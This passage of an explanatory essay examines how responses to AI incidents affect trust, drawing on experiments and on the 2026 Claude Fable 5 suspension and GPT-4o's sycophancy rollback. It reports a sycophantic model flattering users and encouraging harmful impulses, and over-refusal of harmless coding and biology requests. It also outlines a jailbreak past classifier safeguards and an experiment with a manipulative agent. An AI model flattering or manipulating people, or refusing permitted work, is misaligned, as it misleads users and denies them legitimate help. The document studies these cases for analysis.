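# When responses to AI incidents damage trust more than the incidents themselves

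## How a response can cost trust, and how to tell

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or in which someone credibly reports that it could. The company that runs the system, or sometimes a government, then has to decide how to respond. It can warn users, fix the fault, go back to an older version or withdraw the system entirely. The response may reassure people, but it may also do damage of its own by alarming people who had noticed nothing wrong or by removing something they had come to rely on. This problem is much older in medicine, consumer goods and elections. Authorities there have halted vaccines, recalled products and annulled votes, and researchers have had longer to study what happened to trust afterwards.

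An early AI example is Replika, an app in which people talk to an AI companion. In 2023 its maker tightened the age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a feature for paying subscribers, for all users. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. The paper treats the removal as a natural experiment, a change that researchers can study as if they had arranged it. Its hypothesis is that users felt their companion had become somebody else, and that some of them mourned the loss.

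The age checks suggest that the worry was about minors. If so, many of the people who lost something were adults the original problem had never affected, and any anger they felt towards the company came from the remedy. But leaving the feature in place might also have reduced trust, among parents for instance. Blaming the response for the damage assumes that trust would have been higher if the company had acted differently, which nobody could observe.

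### From a warning to a recall

The responses run roughly from mild to drastic:

| Response | What happens | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | The company or an authority tells people about the danger | Nothing |
| Targeted fix | The company repairs the particular fault or bars the users who exploited it | Nothing, for nearly everyone |
| Restricted feature | The company limits or switches off one function | That function |
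| Rollback | The company replaces a model or software version with an earlier one, and the service continues | Whatever the newer version did better |
| Pause | A company or authority temporarily stops training, release or use, and says it intends to resume | Anything from nothing to the whole service |
| Suspension | An authority orders a stop to use, or the company stops in order to comply | The whole service, until the authority relents |
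| Recall | The maker withdraws or corrects a product that people already have | The product, or only the time it takes to correct it |

This ordering is rough. Pausing a model's training doesn't take anything away from current users, but pausing its use can cut them off completely, and a recall that only requires a software fix may bother people less than a suspension. A response is drastic when it removes a whole product, service or result from everyone who relies on it. One example is the US order that took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. A proportionate response is the least disruptive one that reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

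Companies that offer AI models over the internet have many options between a warning and a shutdown. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists limits on prompts per hour, filters on what the model produces, bans on high-stakes uses, and continued access for approved customers when everybody else loses it. In one of its imagined incidents, a company raises its hourly limit and people start to run the model as an autonomous agent, in one case to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit but exempts approved customers in fields such as emergency services and energy. In another, attackers get past the model's safeguards faster than the company can patch them and could also hack into the approved accounts, so the company removes the model completely.

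O'Brien and his co-authors expect a shutdown to hurt the businesses and people who depend on a model more than targeted limits would. A shutdown can break applications that other firms have built on the model, and in some industries it could cost lives. This expectation is based on reasoning about how software is used, not on measurements, though their two historical examples are consistent with it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, too soon for much to depend on either. All of these responses also require the company to still control access to the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the company can do little to get them back.

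### Trust in the product, in its kind, and in whoever acts

A claim that trust fell is incomplete unless it specifies whether people lost trust in the product that failed, in the whole class of products it belongs to, or in the company or authority that dealt with the failure. Trust in one can fall while trust in another rises, as when a regulator suspends a chatbot and someone comes to think worse of the chatbot and better of the regulator.

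Distrust of one AI spreads easily to AIs in general. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 684 Americans read about a working day of an assistant named Ezal, described to some as an AI and to others as a human. Ezal either followed standard procedure or deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. Readers then rated, from 1 to 7, how inclined AIs and humans in general are to act immorally. The AI's misdeed raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. The human's misdeed barely changed the rating for humans, from 4.05 to 4.15.

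That asymmetry did not appear in a companion experiment with 720 people, which compared narrower groups, chatbot assistants and human personal assistants, and found that the bad reputation spread in both. The ratings also concern morality in a fictional office, which is related to trust but not the same, and even after Ezal's sabotage people thought AIs less prone to wrongdoing than humans. Still, if one AI's conduct affects opinion of all of them, a very public response to one model's failure probably also affects trust in the makers of other models. Such a change in trust towards products, firms or institutions that had no part in the incident is called a spillover.

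Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that withdrawing a failed system does not restore the trust an institution had before. His best example comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to pick out suspicious claims for childcare benefit, with dual nationality as one of the risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The consequences continued after the authority stopped using the algorithm. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Frimpong does not measure trust, so the case only illustrates his argument. The incident itself also did the damage here, since it is hard to imagine anyone resenting the tax authority for switching the algorithm off.

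Trust is an attitude, and it often differs from trustworthiness, which is whether the thing deserves that trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) uses the standard terms: overtrust is relying on a system more than its performance justifies, undertrust is relying on it less, and calibrated trust matches what the system can do. A response that moves people from overtrust to calibrated trust will look bad in a poll because it lowers trust.

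Collateral distrust, the loss of trust that a response causes beyond what the incident would have caused anyway, is not always harmful. In an experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people dealt with an AI agent that was manipulating them, and one group had an interface that exposed its tactics. That group rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, against 5.02 in the group without the interface. The effect size, d, was −0.84 (the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers), and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. This loss of trust was justified because the agent really was acting in bad faith.

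### What a response does to the people who hear of it

Some people first learn of an incident from the response to it. Ryser and his colleagues found this effect by accident when they surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that language models produce. Among those who used such models, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. But some in this last group had not known about hallucinations until the questionnaire showed them an example. "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure", one of them wrote. An official announcement can do the same to millions of people. The announcement triggers the loss of trust, but the cause is the fault it describes, and people would have been no safer if they hadn't known about it.

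People who hear about a response have to interpret it. They can take a suspension as a sign that the danger is grave, since nobody would take such a step lightly, or equally as a sign that somebody is keeping watch and acts early. Americans could read the pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine by health authorities in April 2021 either way. The facts of the incident do not determine which interpretation people choose, so the same announcement can raise one person's trust and lower another's.

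Withdrawing a product also deprives people of it, however they interpret the decision. This hurts most the people who used the product most and were happiest with it. They have to find a substitute, perhaps overnight. Some may still believe everything the model tells them but never again build a business on it, because they have learned that it can be withdrawn. A survey question about whether the model's answers are accurate would not detect this loss of trust.

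People also learn from a response how the company or authority makes decisions, including whether it had a plan, what evidence it wanted, whom it told and when, and whether it gave the same account a week later. O'Brien and his co-authors recommend that developers decide in advance what will trigger action, state in contracts that they may impose restrictions, notify customers, and arrange fallbacks for those who cannot do without the service. The main purpose is to let companies act fast and limit harm. These steps ought to help trust too, because customers who have read the conditions for a shutdown beforehand can see that it isn't arbitrary.

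### Why a before-and-after poll cannot settle it

Suppose 67% of people trusted a product in April and 48% in June, and an incident in May was followed a week later by a suspension. The June poll was taken after both events, so the results can't show how much of the 19-point drop each one caused, though headlines will attribute all of it to the suspension.

Judging whether a response cost trust requires a counterfactual, the level of trust in June if the same incident had occurred but the response had been different. Nobody can observe that level, so every claim that a response backfired or worked depends on an estimate, good or bad.

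An example with invented numbers shows how such an estimate works. A tutoring app operates in two countries, and in May news breaks in both that it has given children dangerous advice. The government of country A suspends the app, but it stays available in country B while the company repairs it. Monthly polls since January show that trust was already falling by one point a month in both countries before the news.

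| Share who trust the app | April | June, if the old trend had continued | June, actual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (suspension) | 67% | 65% | 48% | 17 points |
| Country B (repair) | 63% | 61% | 52% | 9 points |

An interrupted time series projects the old trend forward and measures how far later polls depart from it. In country A, this reduces the apparent damage from 19 points to 17, because trust would have fallen two points anyway. It does not separate the effect of the incident from the effect of the suspension. Polls from the week between them would help somewhat, although news of the incident would still have been spreading then.

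Country B is a comparison group because people there heard of the same incident but saw a repair instead of a suspension. Trust there fell 9 points below the trend. If country A would also have lost 9 points with a repair alone, its 19-point fall consists of 2 points from the earlier decline, 9 from the incident followed by a repair, and 8 from suspending instead of repairing.

The comparison depends on that "if". Country A's government may have suspended the app because more children had been harmed there, in which case the incident itself caused some of the 8-point loss. This problem is common in real cases. Authorities tend to take drastic measures after the worst incidents, so drastic measures will tend to accompany large losses of trust even where they do no harm. And even if the response did cause the 8-point loss, that loss may be warranted.

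The manipulation experiment contains an example of the trap. The researchers asked participants four questions about their trust in AI in general before and after the study, and trust fell in the group with the warning interface. Anyone who had surveyed only that group would have blamed the warning. But trust also fell on all four questions in the group without the warning, and the drop was clearly larger with the warning on only one of them, whether AI assistants have users' best interests in mind (d = −0.32). Before the second measurement, the researchers told both groups about the agent's hidden incentive, so the shared decline mixes the effect of being manipulated with the effect of finding out.

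A recovery in trust can also mislead, because the response may not have caused it. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people watched a language model answer 20 trivia questions, with an error planted in the third. Each person then got one of three remedies: a confidence score, an explanation of what the system could do, or a chance to give feedback. Trust dropped at once and then recovered, quickly at first and more slowly later, and it did so equally under all three remedies. A company that had used only one of them might have credited it with the recovery, when time and a run of good answers may have been enough.

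### What experiments on repair have found

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people different responses to the same failure, which provides a comparison group. But the failures are small and the responses mild, and no experiment has tested the suspension of a national AI service.

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people online to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot. After some small talk, Drew told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, the correction came from Drew for a third of the participants, from a web page for another third, and from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry for the rest. People gave up the false belief to a similar extent in all three groups, but they rated Drew as more trustworthy when it had corrected itself. Drew's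 average trustworthiness rating on a 7-point scale was 5.59 in that group, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry made the correction (d = 0.61) and 4.76 when the web page did (d = 0.64).

The participants' comments show both readings of a response. One who got the correction from Drew thought the willingness to check made Drew "appear more honest". Another, who got it from Dr. Kerry, decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" an intention to lie, though Drew had made the same small talk before the same error in both cases. Participants who rated both found Dr. Kerry, who had stepped in to correct Drew, more trustworthy than Drew (5.29 against 4.79).

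Sen and Lee's design cannot establish their conclusion that self-correction was the only method that did not damage the chatbot's credibility. They measured trust once, at the end, and had no group in which the error stood uncorrected, so self-correction may have preserved trust, raised it, or lowered it less than the other methods did. Their test statistics also imply that the analysis included about 102 people, not 120, and the confidence intervals are wide, with the advantage over Dr. Kerry ranging from 0.18 to 1.44 points. The experiment does support the claim that people judge a product differently according to who responds to its failure, even when the response is equally effective. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that this carries over from a chatbot's remark about spinach to a company that acts before its regulator does.

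Announcing a change can by itself have a large effect on trust. In an older experiment, reported in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) asked 300 people to identify shapes or animals with the help of a simulated AI. The AI got 80% of the answers right in the first round, 20% in the second and 80% again in the third. Before the third round, some participants read a message from the AI: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, or a notice that its model had been updated. Others read nothing. Trust had fallen by roughly 0.7 points on a 7-point scale after the bad round. The update notice raised it above its starting level, to about 0.7 points higher than among participants who read nothing. Trust was lowest after the denial, about a full point lower than after the update notice.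 The AI's accuracy was the same for everybody, so the messages alone produced these differences.

A rise in polled trust after a rollback or repair needs as much scrutiny as a fall, because people seem to assume that an update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this assumption with 280 people who trained a small software agent to collect coloured balls on a grid without stepping in lava. After each round of corrections, most participants saw the old and new versions of the agent side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse. When an update had made it worse overall, people who watched both versions on the familiar board picked the better one only 42% of the time, which is below chance. People who watched them on a board that brought out the differences between the versions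 picked the better one 72.7% of the time.

Not every experiment finds that the response matters. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) tested whether an AI's intervention (proactive, reactive or none) changed how much trust people lost in an adviser after an error. The researchers expected that it would, but they found no significant difference and concluded that the error itself mattered most. This does not prove that the response had no effect. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), by contrast, people who built LEGO cars under an AI assistant's guidance trusted it significantly more when it admitted its mistakes than when it did nothing about them, and admitting them early tended to work better.

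Nearly all of these results come from questionnaires, and what people say about trust can differ from what they do. TU Dortmund describes an online experiment in which 261 people saw a conversational AI fail and then try to restore their trust. Human-style repairs such as apologies restored the trust people reported about as well as explanations of the system's behaviour did, but people who got explanations were significantly more likely to keep using the system.

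## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, June 2026

In June 2026, an order from the US government took Claude Fable 5, a popular AI model, away from everyone who used it, something no experiment has done. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time a government's intervention had ended general access to a model. The public had apparently heard nothing about the fault behind the order until the order came, so people were reacting almost entirely to the response.

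### From release to restoration

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners who use it to defend computer systems, while Fable 5 was for the general public. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request, for instance about hacking or biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

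The government's letter arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21pm Washington time. It barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The technology blog Digital Applied (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company it needs an export licence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that officials had so far given their evidence only verbally. The company switched both models off for all customers within hours.

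Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the talks had produced "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been on the market for three days before it was taken offline, returned worldwide on 1 July after almost nineteen days.

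The less guarded of the two models returned first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models. They could vet a hundred or so organisations but not the general public.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans too

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Estimating which country a user was in would not have helped, because the order covered foreign nationals inside the US as well as abroad. Anthropic could only be sure of complying by blocking all users.

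With some notice, the company might have kept the service running for customers who had already proved their identity. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need to check users' nationality. A drawback of such checks is that people would have to hand over identity documents to use a chatbot.

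Officials may not have minded the wider effect. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. A voluntary withdrawal would have cut off just as many people, but the company could have chosen the time and warned its customers.

### What the government feared, and what the jailbreak showed

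The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The administration feared that hostile actors could do the same.

Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 supports much of the government's case. The company says the model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind safeguards. If those safeguards fail, anyone with an account has something close to Mythos 5. Three days after the release, somebody had shown a way past them. An official reading Amazon's report on 12 June could not know how much further the method would go. A suspension, unlike a cyberattack, can be reversed, which is a good reason to act before the facts are known.

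According to Anthropic, the jailbreak was modest. Fable 5 identified some software vulnerabilities and wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, the export control did not keep any of the capabilities in Amazon's report from China, because a Chinese company already had a model with all of them.

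These tests show that the reported results gave attackers nothing new, but not that the same method would have failed on a harder and more dangerous task. On that point, Anthropic cites how its safeguards work. Small AI systems called classifiers screen each request, and the company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak only got requests within this margin past the classifiers and came nowhere near getting the dangerous ones through. In thousands of hours of testing before the release, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful uses.

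All of this comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, and its account changed slightly. On 12 June it mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the exploit code until its account of 30 June. The change doesn't make the first statement false, since Anthropic was working from what it had seen within a few hours, but a sceptical reader could fairly notice it.

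The best outside check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the order. CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI therefore apparently thought well of safeguards that its own department's order had treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and safeguards can be strong overall and still have a specific weakness.

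Lutnick's public explanation describes an approval but leaves open how dangerous the jailbreak had been and whether the order had been necessary. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that his department had spent the weeks working with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" and to bring the different parts of the government into agreement.

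The only technical change between 12 June and 30 June was one new classifier. It blocks the method from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and the blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the fix added little security if Anthropic is right about the jailbreak. If the jailbreak was more serious than Anthropic says, the fix may have mattered a great deal. The government eventually accepted this targeted fix, which Anthropic could have made with the model online, at the risk of leaving a known jailbreak open for up to two weeks.

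That would probably have been the proportionate response, judging by what has come out since, though this was less obvious on 12 June. Even given what it knew then, the government can be blamed for how it acted, sending a letter on a Friday evening that didn't tell the company what was wrong. Anthropic says it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, if they do so through a transparent process set out in law. It also objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because no company can make a model that resists every jailbreak. That is true as far as anyone knows, but it won't reassure people who think the abilities behind the safeguards are too dangerous to release at all.

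Some people had reason to suspect another motive. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. An order against the same company a few months later could look like punishment. On the other hand, *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that the government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, which suggests a broader worry about powerful models. (The article discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, sits on the board of Amazon, where the jailbreak report came from.)

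### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout. People who used Claude through its app or its coding tool were returned to Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied, so the suspension worked much like a rollback for them. Developers whose software called Fable 5 directly got error messages. Many users therefore had the fallback that O'Brien and his co-authors recommend, but Anthropic could not give the advance notice they also recommend because it had received none itself.

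Some descriptions of the damage were much more dramatic. The security company ESET wrote on Facebook that critical systems across Europe "just… stopped" overnight, and the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. They did lose access, but the model came out on a Tuesday and went offline that Friday. Few hospitals had probably come to depend on it by then, though the same order six months later would have done far more harm.

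The longer-lasting damage came when the model returned. Fable 5 had launched with a wider safety margin than any earlier Claude model, and users had already complained that it refused harmless requests. The new classifier increased these refusals in routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic admitted when it announced the change. Within days, some users reported that the model refused basic biology questions and had become more restrictive with code. Anthropic replied that it would try in the coming weeks to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately.

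Other complaints that week were about money. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after a short period they would have to pay for it separately. Anthropic partly gave in and extended their access until 12 July. The pricing has no obvious connection to the order, but a survey of Claude users in early July would have recorded both grievances as one drop in satisfaction.

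### How allies reacted

European politicians talked mostly about the United States and hardly mentioned the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected their statements over the following weekend and Monday. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The former British security minister Tom Tugendhat criticised his own country, which he thought had put safety ahead of building competitive AI.

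The order discriminated against foreigners on paper, but Americans lost Fable 5 at the same moment and for the same nineteen days. Only the early return of Mythos 5 favoured American users. The fact that Americans also lost access made little difference to the reaction. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that the dependence was something Europeans "have always known, but never really felt".

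Some of the speakers had already been arguing for technological sovereignty, meaning that Europe should control the models, data centres and data it depends on. The order gave them a vivid example, but they would have made the same case that week without it. Renew Europe's *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), in which the liberal group condemned the order, appeared on 15 June, one day before a European Parliament debate on technological sovereignty that the group had requested. Bruno Retailleau, who called the order a "wake-up call", was running for the French presidency. The European Commission had presented a sovereignty plan on 3 June, nine days before the order, with a target of tripling the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Critics thought the plan weak because only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard.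 Several European governments had already stopped using Microsoft in parts of their public infrastructure.

Leaders with something to negotiate responded differently. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, a few days after the order, Emmanuel Macron led talks with the other leaders and with AI executives, including Amodei. They explored how "trusted partners" might deploy the most advanced models, as Bloomberg reported in *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Macron wanted Europe to get access to American AI, which suggests that he had not lost confidence in the model. It also reflects how few alternatives he had, since France's Mistral, the strongest European developer, was still behind its American rivals.

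At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris the same week, the French and German governments called for European sovereignty in AI. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said there that "rules can change overnight", The Innovator reported. The French government's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, urged every organisation to keep an up-to-date risk assessment before committing to a supplier, particularly an American one.

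### Whether companies changed suppliers

Companies' behaviour is a better test than speeches of how strong the distrust was, because changing a software supplier is expensive.

The Innovator reported from VivaTech that several of Europe's largest corporations and some governments were dropping contracts with US technology providers and moving the business to European firms. Most of these decisions probably predated the US order. The fair opened less than a week after it, and large companies do not usually choose a new supplier, negotiate a contract and prepare a press conference in five days.

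The same problem affects reports that companies were spreading their risk. In *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, an analysis for Reuters, Marchandon describes restrictions on US models as pushing large companies to do this faster. But the executives he spoke to at Siemens, Renault, Orange and the software company ChapsVision said they already used a mixture of American, Chinese and European models. Siemens, for example, uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European ones. Using several models protects a company against losing any one of them, but it has little to do with European sovereignty, and a company that did it before June can't have done it because of the order.

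Many companies did not want to switch at all. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, written while Fable 5 was still offline, quotes Zach Meyers of the research institute Centre on Regulation in Europe, who finds that most businesses care more about deploying AI and how well it performs than about sovereignty. He sees companies with valuable trade secrets as exceptions. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre CNRS, expects firms to resist sovereignty wherever they think it will cost more or work less well. Another worry in the article is that nervous companies will not adopt AI, which would avoid dependence on a supplier but forgo the benefits.

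"Dependent but relaxed?" (translated title) reports the largest survey since the order. Clemens Fuest, Jonas Hennrich and Klaus Wohlrabe of the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, surveyed 5,600 German companies in July 2026. The figures below are from Kiara (2026), an AI-assisted summary on the website European Cloud. Of the companies, 88% used American cloud services, software or AI, and 31% called themselves strongly dependent on them, compared with 70% in advertising. Only 32% considered their dependence very risky, a few weeks after the most publicised shutdown of an American AI model so far. Among companies aware of the risks, 42% planned to do nothing about them, and those that did act preferred cheap measures.

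So most German managers were not alarmed in July. But the survey asked about all kinds of digital services, and a company may reasonably think that losing one chatbot model has little bearing on its accounting software. The figures also don't show whether opinion changed after the order. The 32% who considered their dependence very risky in July would suggest a large effect if the share had been 20% in May, but not if it had been 35%.

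Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, repeatedly asks companies similar questions, so its results can be roughly compared. In the autumn of 2025, 60% of the companies it surveyed had little or no trust in the United States, as heise online's *Digital Sovereignty* reported. In Bitkom's *Midterms* (2026), published at the end of October 2026, 59% doubted that the country was reliable. Euro Security's *German Bitkom* gives an earlier figure of 93% for companies that would prefer AI from Germany, and Bitkom's *Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026), from November, gives 96%. The figures for actual use come from Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026), a telephone survey of 603 companies with at least 20 employees, conducted from early July to mid-August.

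| German companies, in Bitkom's surveys | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust the US (2025) or doubt its reliability (2026) | 60% | 59% |
| Would prefer AI from Germany | 93% | 96% |
| Use ChatGPT (share of companies that use AI) | 70% | 76% |
| Use Microsoft Copilot (same) | 28% | 35% |
| Use Google Gemini (same) | 22% | 28% |

The three most popular American products all gained users, while no company in the survey reported using Mistral. If the order caused distrust of other American AI companies, that distrust was too weak to stop their growth in Germany. It may still have slowed their growth, since nobody knows how many companies would have been using ChatGPT by August without the order. Six weeks is also a short time to replace a supplier. Only 3% of the companies that used AI used Claude, so the shutdown directly affected very few of them.

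The attitudes in the table also barely changed, though the first row compares two differently worded questions. However, Bitkom reported in November that the United States was losing favour as a source of AI, where the earlier survey had found 51% of companies willing to prefer it. The order may explain some of that decline, but trust in the United States had already been falling quickly, from 51% of companies in January 2025 to 38% that autumn, and many other things could have kept it falling.

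Even before the order, many managers considered it realistic that a cloud provider might unilaterally cut them off. The consultancy Lünendonk & Hossenfelder surveyed 155 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland between December 2025 and January 2026. According to heise online's *Cloud dependency*, 83% held this view, but only 57% had a plan for changing providers. Ordinary Germans were in a similar position in Bitkom's survey *Große Mehrheit wünscht sich digitale Technik, Software und Services aus Europa* (2026), published in April. A third had deliberately chosen a European provider at some point, and 55% thought switching was too much trouble.

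This makes it hard to interpret the usage figures as a sign of trust. A company that expects to be cut off one day may still buy more American AI because it has looked at the alternatives and decided to accept the risk. Its distrust could stay hidden in these figures for years, then show up quickly if a European model became good enough to replace the American ones.

### Whose trust fell

The episode did not damage the model's reputation for ability. European politicians complained about losing it, Macron tried to get it back, and the suspension showed how powerful the US government thought it was. After 1 July, users complained that the safeguards kept them from using those abilities. Some of them may have trusted Fable 5 less to do their work, and the response to the incident was to blame for that.

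The effect on Anthropic is less clear. Customers saw the company object to the order, apologise and get the model back within three weeks. They also learned that the company could not promise to keep a product available. Bove lists another government shutdown of Anthropic's models among the risks to its plan to sell shares to the public. Any American developer faces the same risk, so it gave customers little reason to leave Anthropic for OpenAI.

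Most of the anger was at the US government as gatekeeper, the party that decides who may use American AI. Almost all of it was a reaction to the order, since no attack had taken place, Anthropic knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm, and a quiet repair would hardly have made the news. In that sense the order is a clear case of collateral distrust. The extent of that distrust is much less certain. It is easy to find in speeches but barely shows in surveys of companies that had lost much of their trust in Washington a year earlier.

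Comparing the order with a quiet repair also favors Anthropic. If the jailbreak had gone further than Amazon's researchers showed, and a foreign intelligence service had used it while officials waited for more evidence, both the company and the government would have lost far more trust than they did. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the United States may have had legitimate security reasons, but that the way it intervened put its influence at risk, because allies may respond to unilateral control by relying less on American AI. The government would have met part of that objection if it had given a reason and spent a few days in talks with the company and allied governments. But Washington would still have been able to turn the model off, which is what Philippe and Salla were complaining about.

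## Rollback and removal by the maker: GPT-4o and Google's image generator

When Claude Fable 5 went offline, its users could blame the US government. OpenAI made its own decisions about GPT-4o, long the standard model in ChatGPT, so users knew to blame the company. It intervened four times between April 2025 and February 2026. Two of these interventions were responses to an AI incident, and the other two, which set off the largest protests, were product decisions.

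| Date | What OpenAI did | Why | What users lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | Rolled back an update to GPT-4o | Incident: the new version flattered users and encouraged harmful impulses | A version less than a week old |
| 7 August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Product decision: the launch of GPT-5 | The model they knew, though paying users soon got it back |
| September 2025 | Sent emotional messages to other models | Incident: reports of users in crisis, and a lawsuit over a boy's death | GPT-4o's answers to those messages |
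| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Product decision: few people still used it | GPT-4o, this time for good |

### The flattering update, April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published on 2 May, this signal and other changes had each looked like an improvement on their own, but together they probably weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

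Besides complimenting people, the new version confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The usual word for this is sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

A few of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, although none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update because of those results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

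OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April and watched the reactions over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the flattery quickly but not completely. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. People therefore had the flattering model for four or five days, and they could use ChatGPT throughout.

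OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, after restoring the old version. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", but was delighted by the much fuller account of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. In the second account, OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it didn't expect people to notice much difference. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future, and to treat a bad personality as a reason to stop a launch.

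One blogger's satisfaction doesn't show whether ChatGPT's users trusted OpenAI, and no survey seems to have asked them about the rollback. There is little reason to think it harmed OpenAI. It returned people to a version they had been using the week before, and those who liked the flattering one had barely had time to get used to it. Users also lost the update's improvements, such as fresher data, but this does not seem to have bothered many of them.

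### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, August 2025

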